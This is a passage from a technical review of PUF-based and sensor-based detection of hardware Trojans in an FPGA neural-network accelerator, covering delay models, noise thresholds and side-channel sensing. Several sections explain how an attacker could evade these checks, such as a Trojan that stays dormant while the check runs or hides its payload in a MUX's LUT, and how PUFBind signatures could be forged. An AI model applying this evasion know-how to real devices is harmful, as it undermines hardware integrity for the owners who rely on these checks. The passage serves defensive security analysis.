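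This could happen often. The random differences of four stages add up to only about a quarter of what 64 stages produce, while the signals still pass through all the bypass MUXs and the wires to the arbiter. A fixed difference in those parts could decide every race. Imam and colleagues correct such imbalances with extra stages. Software chooses the settings of these stages for each board and then keeps them fixed. Hou and colleagues' PUF might need a similar correction, possibly a different one for each set, before single sets gave useful responses.

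If only one set is affected, a quicker method can find it while keeping more of the challenge active. The tester numbers the sets from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary. The first run activates the eight sets whose first digit is 1, and the next three runs do the same for the other digits, so each of these runs keeps 32 challenge bits active. The affected set's digit is 1 if the corresponding run gives a mismatch and 0 if it gives a match. A fifth run activates every set except the one found, and gives a full match if no other set is affected. If it doesn't, the tester can go back to activating the sets one by one.

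### Racing signals through the wiring itself

Hou and colleagues' PUF receives only copies of the control bits, so rerouting a wire between two PEs would not change its challenge.

For the die-to-die wiring on an interposer, *InterPUF* instead places the delay stages along the routes themselves, so that two signals race through neighbouring routes of equal length. A signal takes slightly longer to pass through a crossed stage than a straight one. The check starts with every stage crossed to find the slower route. It then switches that route's stages to straight, one at a time, until the signal on that route arrives first. The number of stages switched is the route's threshold.

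Suppose a route is 12 picoseconds behind its neighbour and each changed stage saves it 5 picoseconds. The route wins after three changes, so its threshold is 3. If a hidden circuit or a detour adds 20 picoseconds, the route is 32 picoseconds behind and its threshold rises to 7. Thresholds on an untouched interposer should be close together, so a 7 among many 3s would stand out even without an enrolled record. The pair of routes with the unusual threshold also shows where the change is.

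This method would detect some changes that never appear in a control bit. However, the evidence comes from simulations, and the method needs many pairs of routes with nearly equal delays. Connections between PEs usually pass through registers, which hold each signal until the next clock cycle and so erase small differences in arrival time. An accelerator would probably need extra paths around those registers before two signals could race through its interconnect.

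## How many responses must differ before tampering can be inferred?

Noise changes a few of a PUF's responses even on an untouched device. A tester who compares responses with the enrolled record, as Hou and colleagues did, therefore needs a threshold for how many mismatches are too many to attribute to noise. That threshold depends on how many responses a flipped control bit changes and how many change from noise alone. For bits near the start of the PUF, the two numbers can be about the same.

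### Two delay models

FPGA designers build arbiter PUFs in two ways, and Imam and colleagues give a model for each. For the crossing design, applying the stage-by-stage rule given earlier to the whole row gives the final gap between the signals:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}w_i\,\Phi_i(c),\qquad \Phi_i(c)=(1-2c_i)(1-2c_{i+1})\cdots(1-2c_n)$$

n is the number of stages and c is the challenge. The weights w are delay differences that stay fixed for a given PUF. Each Φᵢ is +1 if the signals cross an even number of times from stage i onwards and −1 if they cross an odd number of times. The last, Φₙ₊₁, is always +1. In vector notation, Δ = w·Φ(c).

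For the four-stage PUF in the earlier example, the weights are 2.5, −2, 2, −0.5 and 0 picoseconds. The challenge 0000 has no crossings, so the gap is the sum of the weights, 2 picoseconds. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of its own term and all earlier ones, so flipping the third bit changes the gap to −2.5 + 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −3 picoseconds.

In a non-crossing design, each signal stays on its own track, and the challenge bit selects one of two routes within both tracks. The gap is then

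$$\Delta=\kappa+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,w_i$$

The constant bias κ is the sum of all delay differences that the challenge can't change, such as those from the wires between stages and the last connection to the arbiter. Flipping a challenge bit changes the delay gap only by that bit's weight. A large κ explains why Imam and colleagues' non-crossing PUF gave the same response to every challenge.

### How visible is a flipped bit?

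For the crossing design, we can find the chance that a flip changes the response by splitting the sum that makes up the gap into two parts. Let A be the total of the terms that the flip reverses and B the total of the others. The gap is A + B before the flip and −A + B after it, so its sign changes exactly when |A| > |B|.

A flip at stage k reverses k terms and leaves n + 1 − k alone. Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A and B are then also normal, with standard deviations in the ratio √k to √(n + 1 − k). If each is divided by its standard deviation and the pair is plotted as a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The probability is the share of directions in which A outweighs B:

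$$P_k=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{k}{n+1-k}}$$

Equal weights are a simplification, because most weights combine delays from two neighbouring stages, but the first and last come from only one and so have half the variance. Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye, in *On the Response Entropy of APUFs*, derived an exact formula for any two challenges that accounts for this difference. The estimates given earlier for Hou and colleagues' PUF agree with it. Stangherlin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Design Exploration and Security Assessment of PUF-on-PUF Implementations*, simulated the same situation.

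| Flipped stage, out of 64 | Crossing, equal weights | Crossing, exact formula | Crossing, simulated | Non-crossing, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 32 | 50% | 49.5% | — | 8% |
| 64 | 92% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

The last column assumes that the gap averages zero over all challenges, so a flip in effect reverses one of 64 equal terms. Setting κ itself to zero gives a slightly different rate, about 5.6%, because the bits are 0 and 1 rather than −1 and +1. Bias lowers the rate quickly. If it shifts the average gap by two standard deviations, about 98% of the responses are identical and a flip changes only 1% of them.

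These are averages over many PUFs, and an individual PUF can perform much worse. On about one chip in ten, the first weight would be so small that flipping the first challenge bit would change fewer than 1% of the responses. The owner can measure this at enrolment by inverting one challenge bit at a time and counting how many responses change.

Hou and colleagues saw mismatches of 2% to 9% with one Trojan. These rates fit a flip near the start of a crossing PUF, but in a non-crossing PUF with little bias, the flip could be at any stage.

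### How much noise to expect

Imam and colleagues measured noise on 17 Arty A7 boards, which carry a small Xilinx FPGA. Their own PUF keeps the signals on separate tracks and combines the outputs of four arbiters with XOR. Its average reliability was 93.62%. Reading each response seven times and taking the majority raised reliability to 97.31%, leaving a mismatch rate of about 2.7%.

Hou and colleagues' PUF has only one arbiter, so it may be less noisy than a PUF that XORs the outputs of four, where a single wrong output makes the result wrong. If the four arbiters' errors were independent, a total error rate of 6.4% would mean about 1.7% for each arbiter. Imam and colleagues' plain crossing PUF, with 20 challenge bits, was 99.2% to 99.8% reliable.

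Voting helped less than one might expect. If every reading had the same 6.4% chance of being wrong, a majority of seven would fail about once in 2,000 challenges, but the measured rate was some 50 times higher. The errors are concentrated in challenges where the race is nearly a tie. *APUF-SNG* (2026), which describes a circuit that uses these near-ties to generate random bits, gives the probability of a 1 as

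$$P(1)=F\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where F is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the size of the noise. A gap of three σ gives the same response 99.9% of the time. A gap of one σ gives it 84% of the time, which seven-fold voting improves to about 98.5%. A gap of zero is a coin toss however often the tester repeats it. Stangherlin and colleagues found a similar limit on custom chips with two layers of PUFs. Seven readings lowered one design's median error rate from 23.5% to 18.5%, but 31 readings lowered it only to 16.5%.

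The usual remedy is to discard unstable challenges at enrolment, but this also makes the check less sensitive to tampering. Suppose the first weight of a crossing PUF is 1 picosecond. Flipping the first bit moves the gap by 2 picoseconds, so it can only change responses whose gap was smaller than that. Discarding every challenge with a gap below 1.5 picoseconds removes about three quarters of the changes that would have revealed the flip. Flips in later stages usually move the gap much further, so a smaller share of the changes they cause is lost.

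### Temperature and voltage

Imam and colleagues also tested one of their PUFs at different temperatures and supply voltages, using 5,000 challenges and repeating each one 50 times. Reliability improved slightly at lower temperatures and voltages. They suggest that the way they tuned the delays may be responsible, but they have not proven this. Because they tested only one PUF, the results don't show whether other boards would behave the same way.

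*Comprehensive Investigation of Security and Quality Metrics for Lightweight Double Arbiter PUF* (2025) reports a much larger test, of 110 FPGAs between 0 and 50 °C, with reference responses recorded at 20 °C. Average reliability was 97.88% at 20 °C and fell to 96.73% at worst, so the mismatch rate rose from 2.1% to 3.3% without any tampering. Running three fast-switching shift registers beside the PUF lowered reliability by only 0.02%. That is encouraging, but three shift registers disturb the chip far less than an accelerator with hundreds of PEs would.

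### Why FPGA routing spoils uniqueness

The plain crossing PUF's high reliability and low uniqueness (2% to 5%) probably have the same cause. Signals that cross between columns of logic on an FPGA take routes of different lengths, and this difference is often too large for noise or manufacturing variation to change which signal arrives first.

*An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016) cites a measurement by Morozov and others in which routing differences were 25.6 times as large as manufacturing differences. If both are normally distributed with spreads in that ratio, two boards should disagree on about 1.8% of responses, close to what Imam and colleagues found.

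Keeping the signals on separate tracks avoids the crossings but doesn't remove all of the asymmetry. According to *Comprehensive Investigation of Security and Quality Metrics for Lightweight Double Arbiter PUF*, DSP blocks and block RAMs interrupt the regular grid and disturb the routing. The arbiter also adds asymmetry because it is usually a flip-flop, and the wires to its data and clock inputs can't be made symmetrical. Imam and colleagues tuned each board separately and still couldn't get uniqueness above about 40% with a single arbiter, so they combined four, which raised it to 48.49%.

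The formulas assume that the weights are equally spread, so they may misestimate how visible a flip is when routing differences are large. One stage with a very long detour could decide most races by itself. Flips in later stages would then nearly always show, while flips in earlier stages would hardly ever show. This is another reason to measure the flip rates on the finished design.

### Setting the threshold

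Suppose noise changes 2.7% of responses, and the tester wants to detect a flip that changes 8%. With the flip, the expected mismatch rate is 10.3%. It is slightly below the sum of the two because noise sometimes restores a response that the flip has changed. Let p₀ be the mismatch rate without tampering and p₁ the rate with it. The number of responses needed is approximately

$$N\approx\left(z\;\frac{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

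The choice of z sets how often the test may be wrong. Allowing 0.1% false alarms and 0.1% missed flips means z = 3.09, which gives N ≈ 360. Exact binomial probabilities give about 375. With 380 responses, the tester would expect about 10 mismatches from noise alone and 39 with the flip. Raising the alarm at 22 or more mismatches keeps both error rates just under 0.1%.

Weaker flips are much more expensive to detect, because the number of responses grows roughly with the square of the precision required:

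| Noise | Flip changes 8% of responses | Flip changes 2% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (similar to the plain crossing PUF) | about 190 | about 1,250 |
| 2.7% (four arbiters, with voting) | about 370 | about 3,700 |
| 6.4% (four arbiters, single readings) | about 670 | about 8,400 |

A flip in the middle of a crossing PUF changes half the responses. At 2.7% noise, 24 responses are enough to detect it, with an alarm at five mismatches.

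Ordinary authentication can use a looser threshold, since a different chip should disagree on about half the responses. Stangherlin and colleagues simulated thresholds five percentage points above the PUF's usual error rate. With 2.7% noise, the threshold would be 7.7%, and a flip that changes 2% of responses would normally go unnoticed.

If Hou and colleagues compared 100 responses in each run and their PUF had 2.7% noise, keeping false alarms below 0.1% would require a threshold of ten mismatches, which none of their runs reached. At 0.5% noise the threshold would be five, and seven of the 15 runs with mismatches reached it. Noise also makes their method of locating the Trojan less reliable, because it looks for a run in which every response matches. At 2.7% noise, 100 untampered responses would all match only about 6% of the time, so the tester would have to look for a run with fewer mismatches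 than the threshold.

The noise estimate has to be accurate for the conditions of the test. If heat raised the mismatch rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, the false-alarm rate of the test with 380 responses would rise tenfold, to nearly 1%. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the owner tests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a daily test would give a false alarm about once every three years, and an hourly test about once every six weeks.

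### Are the responses independent?

The calculation assumes that the responses are independent. Reading the same challenge 370 times wouldn't meet this condition, because the flip either changes that response or doesn't. Nor would using 370 very similar challenges, since they often give the same response. In a five-stage PUF described by Dumoulin and colleagues, the challenges 00000 and 10000 do so about 80% of the time.

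Randomly chosen challenges are much better. For a 64-stage PUF, Dumoulin and colleagues calculate that knowing one response lets an attacker guess another correctly 53.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even when responses are this hard to predict from one another, mismatches can occur together if a change in temperature affects many close races at once. If mismatches always came in groups of five, an extreme case, the tester would need five times as many responses, about 1,850 instead of 370. Repeating the whole test on a clean device at several temperatures would show how much the number of mismatches varies.

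### Can a few configuration words supply enough challenges?

With fixed multiplexer settings, the tester gets only three responses from Hou and colleagues' accelerator, one for each configuration word. Even without noise, a flip that changes 8% of responses would leave all three unchanged 78% of the time.

The tester therefore has to vary the selection, but choosing all 64 bits at random would usually leave out the bit that the Trojan has flipped. If only one multiplexer can select that bit, and it chooses from the nine bits in the word, the challenge includes the flipped bit about one time in nine. A flip rate of 8% then falls to 0.9%, and the test needs about 16,000 responses.

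Keeping one control bit selected and varying the other 63 would be more efficient and still leave plenty of different challenges. Testing all 198 to 220 control bits in this way, with 370 responses each, takes between 73,000 and 81,000 responses. At a millisecond per response, as in Blionas and Andreatos's PUF, that is less than a minute and a half. The enrolled responses would fit in about 10 kilobytes.

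The designer could shorten the test further by choosing the order of the stages. The matrix has 64 multiplexers for 22 lines of PEs, so each line can feed two or three stages. If every line fed one of the last 22 stages, the tester could check each control bit at a stage where a flip should change at least 60% of the responses. Two dozen responses per bit would then be enough, or about 5,000 in total. Hou and colleagues do not say which stages their lines feed.

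## Which Trojans does the PUF check miss, and can it be deceived?

Collecting more responses helps only if the Trojan has changed a control bit that reaches the PUF. While a Trojan is dormant, the PUF receives the correct challenge and returns the enrolled responses, apart from noise. Hou and colleagues don't discuss this limit. In their experiment with two Trojans, they compared the original responses with "triggered CRPs", so the Trojans were already active.

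A tester can easily activate a Trojan that responds to a configuration word by loading each of RNA's three modes in turn. The flip appears as soon as the accelerator enters the attacker's chosen mode. An attacker could make activation harder by adding a second condition, such as a counter.

A Trojan that waits for a 24-bit pattern in an image is much harder to find this way. Almost no ordinary image contains the pattern, so running the network on test images during the check would rarely reveal it. Finding the dormant circuit would take other evidence, such as physical measurements of the chip.

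### Checking during inference

The owner could instead run the check while the accelerator is in service, to detect the Trojan when the attacker uses it. *InterPUF* proposes something similar for die-to-die wiring, with repeated checks when the system starts or is lightly loaded. These would detect a Trojan that stays on once triggered, like the persistent versions Ahmed and colleagues built, but would probably miss one that is active only while the attacker's image passes through, because the accelerator is busy then.

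Checking during that image is difficult because the PUF is slow. RNA's clock cycle lasts 4 nanoseconds, and the Trojan may be active for only a few cycles. Even if the PUF gave one response every microsecond, the 370 responses needed to detect a weak flip would take 0.37 milliseconds, or about 92,500 cycles. Checking every control bit would take about 75 milliseconds.

A register could copy the control bits at one instant and hold them for the PUF to test. The Trojan would then not have to stay active for the test, but the register would still have to copy the bits in one of the few cycles while the Trojan is active. The owner would also need enrolled responses for every mode and a noise threshold measured with the accelerator running.

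An attacker who knows about the PUF has a simple answer to occasional checks. The PUF needs a signal to start each race, and the Trojan can use the same signal to switch itself off. If t is the trigger and e is 1 during a check, the Trojan flips the control bit only when

$$t \land \neg e = 1$$

A Trojan can evade the PUF check by staying dormant while the check runs, which takes at most one extra LUT. Running the check continuously would prevent this, because the Trojan would then have to stay dormant all the time.

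### Where the PUF reads the control bits

The mismatches that Hou and colleagues measured suggest that their PUF reads the control bits after the Trojan's XOR gate, which it must do to detect the tampering. But an attacker who knew the layout could put the gate on the wire between the PUF's connection and the MUX. The PUF would then read the correct bit even though the MUX received the wrong one.

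Moving the PUF's connection closer to the MUX helps, but it cannot catch a Trojan inside the LUT that implements the MUX. A two-input MUX uses only three inputs of a six-input LUT, so the attacker can connect the trigger signal to a spare input and rewrite the LUT's contents to select the wrong data signal whenever the trigger is 1. No wire then carries a flipped control bit for the PUF to read.

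The attacker would have to change one LUT for each bit of data that the MUX switches, for example 16 LUTs for 16-bit numbers, and route the trigger to each of them. This is more work than adding one XOR gate, but the payload needs no additional LUTs. Design software might produce this arrangement automatically, since it often merges small gates into neighbouring LUTs.

The check is therefore most useful against an attacker who doesn't know about the PUF or can't choose where to put the Trojan. Someone who edits the finished bitstream can find the PUF and choose where to put the Trojan, if they can work out what the circuit does.

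### Trojans that are already there at enrolment

Hou and colleagues compare responses with the "original" ones but don't say when they recorded them. If the Trojan came from a purchased block or a compiler, it would already be in the design at enrolment. What happens next depends on whether it was active then:

| Trojan | Inserted after enrolment | Present at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by a kernel size | Mismatches whenever that mode runs | No mismatches, because the record contains the flip |
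| Triggered by an image, dormant during the check | No mismatches | No mismatches |
| Triggered by an image, active during the check | Mismatches | Mismatches, if it was dormant at enrolment |

The PUF check cannot detect the Trojan that is easiest to detect when added after enrolment if that Trojan was already present at enrolment. Inserting an image-triggered Trojan before enrolment gives an attacker little advantage, because the Trojan would normally be dormant during enrolment and the record would be correct.

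Alanwar, Aboelnaga and colleagues (2016) raised a related objection in *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan*. Methods that compare a suspect design with a trusted one don't work for blocks bought from other companies, because the buyer has no clean version.

Enrolling the chip early doesn't solve this. In *PUFBind* (Swaroopa, Balijabudda and colleagues, 2025), the FPGA's manufacturer records its PUF before the chip enters the supply chain. This record can show that the chip is genuine, but it is made before the customer's accelerator is loaded. Hou and colleagues' PUF is part of the accelerator design, and a new bitstream may change its placement or routing. The owner would then have to enrol it again, and the new record could include the effects of a Trojan that arrived in the same update.

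A better solution would be to enrol the PUF without using the interconnect. The designer knows what the control bits should be in each mode, so a separate register could send those bits to the PUF, and the owner would record the responses. If the interconnect later supplied a flipped bit, the responses would differ, even if the Trojan was already present at enrolment. This needs a trustworthy PUF and register but not a trustworthy accelerator. At one LUT per challenge bit, switching between the two sources would add about 64 LUTs. Hou and colleagues do not describe such an input.

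### Trojans outside the interconnect

The PUF would also miss the Trojans in buses, memory and arithmetic units described earlier, because they leave the interconnect's control bits unchanged.

Hou and colleagues designed the check only for the interconnect. Extending it to the weights would be difficult, because a 64-bit challenge can hold only eight 8-bit weights, and the last layer in Warnecke and colleagues' network alone has about 44,000. Hashing the weights first would reduce them to a short challenge, but the owner could then compare the hash with the correct one without using the PUF.

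### Trojans inside the PUF

The attacker can also tamper with the PUF. In *TroPUF* (July 2026), Marcarelli and Rezaei put Trojans into four PUF designs. The simplest was an ordinary arbiter PUF. The second used the result of an early race to change later challenge bits, the third combined several arbiter PUFs with XOR, and the fourth did both.

They used three triggers: three particular challenges in the right order, a certain number of start pulses, or a challenge whose hash matched a hidden value. Once triggered, the Trojan either forced the output to a fixed value or kept repeating the first response it produced. These are the results for the ordinary arbiter PUF with the trigger that waits for three challenges:

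| Measure | Clean | Dormant Trojan | Triggered Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 48.9% | 48.9% | 1.2% |
| Reliability | 100% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Uniformity | 48.7% | 48.7% | 99.2% |
| Randomness (entropy of the output) | 99.89% | 99.89% | 2.56% |
| Accuracy of a model predicting the responses | 49.3% | 49.3% | 99.5% |

Across all four designs and all three triggers, the dormant versions differed from the clean ones by at most 0.1 percentage points on these measures. Estimated power didn't reveal them either. LUT and flip-flop counts rose slightly, but that would help only someone who knew the correct counts.

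However, the functional tests simulated the circuit's logic without the delays of a real chip, which is why reliability was 100%. This also made the results for dormant Trojans almost inevitable, since inactive logic cannot change the output of such a simulation. On a real FPGA, adding a Trojan after enrolment might shift the PUF's routing and change many responses. If the Trojan was there before enrolment, the owner would have no responses from before it was added to compare against.

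The triggered Trojans would also be poor at hiding an attack on the interconnect. A fixed output would disagree with about half the enrolled responses and set off the alarm immediately. To hide a flipped control bit, an attacker would need the PUF to keep giving the enrolled responses. The simplest way would be to connect the PUF's challenge inputs to the stored configuration word, which is still correct. This needs no trigger and doesn't change the racing paths. If the owner deliberately changed the configuration to test the PUF, the responses would still change as expected.

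Cryptographers have studied other dishonest PUFs. *A Private Quantum Bit String Commitment* (2020) describes one kind whose manufacturer can compute its responses and another that records every challenge it receives. *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2025) analyses a broader class, in which an attacker can combine an honest PUF with almost any computation. For a tamper check, this class would include a PUF that corrects the flipped bit before running the race.

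### Learning to predict the responses

An attacker who has seen enough challenge-response pairs can predict the responses of even an untampered arbiter PUF. Each response depends only on the sign of a weighted sum, w·Φ(c), where c is the challenge. The attacker can calculate Φ(c), so the only unknowns are the weights w, and a 64-stage PUF has 65 of them.

Each pair reveals something about them. In the four-stage example used earlier, the challenge 0000 gives the response 1, and flipping the third bit gives 0. The attacker therefore knows that

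$$w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4+w_5>0$$

$$-w_1-w_2-w_3+w_4+w_5\le0$$

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ must be positive. More pairs narrow the possible weights further. The attacker only needs weights that give the right sign for most challenges, not the exact delays. A standard method such as logistic regression can find such weights.

*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from two earlier studies on how many challenge-response pairs an attacker needs to predict more than 90% of responses. The last column is based on the assumption that the attacker can collect one pair per millisecond.

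| Design | Pairs needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| One arbiter PUF with 64 stages | 2,000 | 2 seconds |
| Two combined with XOR | 8,000–10,000 | 8–10 seconds |
| Four combined with XOR | 30,000–80,000 | 30–80 seconds |
| Six combined with XOR | 800,000–2 million | 13–33 minutes |
| Seven combined with XOR | 2.4–20 million | 40 minutes to 5.6 hours |

Marcarelli and Rezaei generated 50,000 pairs for each design, but their model predicted only 49.3% of the clean arbiter PUF's responses. Going by the figures above, a real arbiter PUF would be easy to learn from that many pairs, so their result reflects the missing delays and doesn't measure security. In the *InterPUF* simulation, a model trained on 8,000 pairs also did no better than guessing, but that design combines at least four arbiter PUFs, so 8,000 pairs may have been too few.

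Adding stages helps much less than adding PUFs. In simulations of more than a million PUFs, Fei and colleagues found little improvement beyond 32 stages. Combining PUFs with XOR increases noise, but it also makes tampering easier to detect. If a flipped bit independently changes 8% of the responses of each of four PUFs, it changes about 25% of the combined responses.

For Hou and colleagues' check, predicting the PUF's responses matters mainly when they leave the device. If a remote owner sends the settings for each challenge and compares the responses with the enrolled ones, an attacker who controls the connection could reply with predictions for an untampered accelerator, even if the real one had been tampered with. In the 380-response test described earlier, predictions with 90% accuracy would produce about 38 mismatches and set off the alarm, which has a threshold of 22. At 97% accuracy,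 they would produce about 11, which would look like ordinary noise.

If the comparison happens on the chip, an attacker has little reason to build a predictor into the Trojan, because giving the PUF a clean copy of the control bits is much simpler.

The owner can also benefit from a model of the PUF. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) notes that a verifier can store one instead of a list of responses. In Hou and colleagues' check, a model could replace separate records for many combinations of skipped sets, but its errors would add to the mismatches.

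### Is a PUF better than comparing the bits?

The designer knows the correct control bits for each kernel size, so a simple circuit could compare them with the actual ones. Two bits can indicate which of the three modes is running. A six-input LUT could take those two bits and four control bits, and output 1 only if all four control bits were correct. For 198 to 220 control bits, this would take 50 to 55 LUTs, plus about a dozen to combine the results.

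That is less than a seventh of the 484 LUTs in Hou and colleagues' PUF. The comparison could run in every clock cycle, so it could detect a Trojan that was active for only one cycle. It would have no noise and need no enrolment, and each LUT would narrow the fault to four control bits, as each set in the PUF does. Hou and colleagues do not compare their method with this simpler one.

Like the PUF check, direct comparison misses dormant Trojans and has the problem of where to read the bits. An attacker could also force its alarm signal to "no fault", and could do the same to a PUF that computes a pass-or-fail signal on the chip. A PUF is harder to deceive than direct comparison when someone outside the device examines its responses, because the attacker then has to produce many correct bits instead of one.

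A keyed checksum can also check the control bits. The owner sends a fresh random number, and the device combines it with the control bits and a secret key to calculate a short code. The owner repeats the calculation with the correct control bits and compares the results. One flipped bit changes the code completely, so the owner needs one answer instead of hundreds. But the device has to store the key, and an attacker who extracts it can forge the codes.

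A PUF can remove the need to store the key. PUFBind does this for programs that run on a small processor inside an FPGA. The chip generates 128 bits from its PUF, and software corrects up to about 13 errors so the key is the same each time. The system combines a hash of this key with a hash of the program and compares the result with a stored signature. In tests, the processor did not run programs that had one changed bit or were bound to a different FPGA. The whole system used 1,671 LUTs, mostly for hashing, and checked a 4-kilobyte program in about 0.1 milliseconds.

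However, PUFBind combines the hashes in a way that an attacker can exploit. Its signature is the XOR of the program's hash and the chip's hash, and it is stored with the program. For example, with four-bit hashes, if the program's hash is 1010 and the signature is 1100, anyone with the file can XOR them to get the chip's hash, 0110. The attacker can then XOR 0110 with a malicious program's hash, 0011, to get the signature 0101, which passes the check. Swaroopa and colleagues' security proof covers a changed program or a changed signature, but not both together. A standard keyed checksum would avoid this problem.

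PUFBind uses the PUF only to produce the key, so correcting errors in the PUF's responses doesn't hide changes in the program. In Hou and colleagues' design, the control bits are the challenge, so the same error correction could remove the evidence of tampering. If flipping a control bit changed 8% of responses, it would alter about 10 of 128 bits, few enough for PUFBind to correct.

A PUF can also tie the check to one particular chip, but only if its responses differ enough from those of other chips. This difference, called uniqueness, was only 2% to 5% for the plain crossing PUF that Imam and colleagues built on FPGAs. A second board would differ from the enrolled one in about 8 to 18 of 380 responses, fewer than the 22 that raise the alarm in the earlier example. An attacker could therefore keep a clean board of the same model and submit its responses in place of the infected board's.

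## Can physical sensing reveal a Trojan that has not been triggered?

A Trojan can escape a PUF check by staying dormant while the check runs, but it is still a physical circuit. Its gates put an extra load on the wires they connect to, which slows signals slightly. Parts of it may switch and draw current, and its cells and wires add capacitance to the power supply. Defenders can use sensors to look for these effects even if they don't know what triggers the Trojan.

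How much a dormant Trojan switches depends on its trigger. The image trigger in Hou and colleagues' Trojan compares incoming data with its pattern during every inference, so part of it switches each time. Their configuration-word trigger has almost no switching activity until the accelerator changes mode. A sensor that responds only to switching would therefore be more likely to detect the image-triggered version.

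### Ring oscillators as voltage sensors

In 2011, Zhang and Tehranipoor, in *RON*, proposed spreading ring oscillators across a chip to monitor its supply voltage. Each oscillator is a loop of inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When nearby logic switches, it draws current and the local voltage dips. The inverters then slow down, and a counter records fewer oscillations. In a measurement of length T, an oscillator with n inverters that each take a time d completes

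$$C=\frac{T}{2nd}$$

cycles. Five inverters that take 20 picoseconds each give 5,000 cycles in a microsecond. If the voltage dips enough to slow them by 1%, the count falls to about 4,950.

In simulation, a small Trojan with 25 gates lowered the nearest oscillator's count from 4,981 to 4,936 cycles. Three oscillators further away lost only five to nine cycles, so the designer needs sensors close to wherever an attacker might put a Trojan.

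Differences between chips are much larger. Across 100 simulated clean chips, the nearest oscillator's count ranged from about 4,400 to 5,350, and only three of 100 infected chips fell outside that range. Zhang and Tehranipoor therefore compared the oscillators on a chip with one another. Suppose all 12 oscillators on one clean chip count 5,000 cycles, and all 12 on a faster clean chip count 5,250. On both chips, the other 11 counts add up to exactly 11 times any one count. A Trojan that slows one oscillator on the faster chip by 1% reduces its count to about 5,198, which looks normal by itself. But the other 11 counts still add up to 57,750, so the ratio rises to 11.11.

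The full procedure has three steps. The first checks each count against the range from clean chips. The second uses principal component analysis to condense the 12 counts into three numbers that capture most of the variation, then looks for chips that lie outside the clean chips' region. The third compares ratios for all 132 ordered pairs of oscillators.

They also tested this on Spartan-3E FPGAs running a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard. For each Trojan they compared 24 infected FPGAs with 24 clean ones:

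| Trojan's size relative to the circuit | Detected from single counts | Detected by principal component analysis | Detected by the full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 1 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 92% |
| 0.25% | 1 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 100% |
| 0.33% | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 100% |

Hou and colleagues' Trojan, at 0.27% of the accelerator, is in the same range. However, Zhang and Tehranipoor placed their Trojans next to one of the oscillators, and detection depended on switching activity as well as size. A 20-gate Trojan that switched often was easier to detect than a 30-gate one that switched less. They say further work is needed on Trojans that rarely or never switch.

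They also don't report testing any clean boards beyond those that set the normal range. With 24 boards, a 25th clean board has an 8% chance of giving the highest or lowest count for any one oscillator. Checking 12 oscillators and 132 ratios gives a clean board many more chances to look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate could be high.

### Supply current measured from outside

Equipment outside the chip can measure the same currents. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) used recordings of the supply current of an AES circuit on a Spartan-6 FPGA. It split each recording into its component frequencies, because a dormant Trojan with a running counter adds a regular pattern that is hard to see in the raw signal. A neural network then classified single recordings. Across eight Trojans, its average accuracy was 89.56% for dormant Trojans and 92.31% for active ones, compared with 50% for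 guessing.

The results for individual Trojans fit the physical explanation. The network found every dormant example of a Trojan whose logic keeps switching with the clock. Its accuracy was only 77.3% for a Trojan that mainly changes leakage current, the small current that flows even through idle transistors.

These figures are for Trojans that the network had already learned to recognise. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each one, using recordings from the same FPGA at 25 °C. The accuracy for dormant Trojans fell to 80.42% when they added the highest level of simulated chip variation they tried. Their article uses "disabled" for both a dormant Trojan and the clean class, so it is unclear whether the clean recordings came from a circuit without a Trojan.

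### Path delays without a clean chip

An extra gate on a signal's path delays the signal whether or not the Trojan has been triggered. Detecting that delay requires knowing how long the signal should take on that particular chip, which is hard to determine. *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor, 2012) proposed a way to estimate this time without a clean chip for comparison.

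The software looks for short sequences of gates that occur often in the design. The designer adds a copy of each sequence near the originals to act as a sensor. Manufacturing variation should affect the copy and the originals in nearly the same way, so the sensor's delay is a good estimate of theirs. For the parts of a path that no sensor matches, the method uses the best and worst delays that the design data allow.

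Suppose sensors measure a delay of 700 picoseconds, give or take 10, over most of a path, and the design data give an estimate of 300, give or take 30, for the rest. The whole path should then take between 960 and 1,040 picoseconds. If a Trojan raises the true delay to 1,100, a tester with a 5% measurement error gets a range of 1,045 to 1,155. The two ranges don't overlap, so the tester can infer that something has changed. If the Trojan raises the delay only to 1,060, the measured range is 1,007 to 1,113. This overlaps the expected range and the result is "no conclusion", so the method can't certify that a path is clean.

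In simulations of ten circuits, Li and colleagues detected 50% to 85% of Trojans that added 3% to 10% to the circuit's delay, compared with 48% to 75% without the sensors. The method was of more benefit in protecting the sensors themselves. It detected a Trojan in a sensor in 58% to 97% of cases, because the prediction no longer matched the clean path.

The method works without a Trojan-free chip as long as the design is Trojan-free. If a Trojan came from a purchased block or a compromised compiler, the predictions would already include its delay. The method suits Trojans that a chip factory adds later, which is the case Li and colleagues considered.

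To apply it to an interconnect Trojan, the tester would also have to time the signal while the accelerator switches mode, because the XOR gate lies on the path of a control bit that changes only then. If the attacker hid the payload in the MUX's own LUT instead, the control bit might arrive almost exactly on time, because a LUT's delay depends little on its contents.

### ChipletQuake and the impedance of the power supply

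Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025), in *ChipletQuake*, measured a property that doesn't require the suspect circuit to switch at all. Impedance describes how much the supply voltage changes when the current varies at a given frequency. In the simplest model, the chip is a capacitor connected to the supply, with impedance

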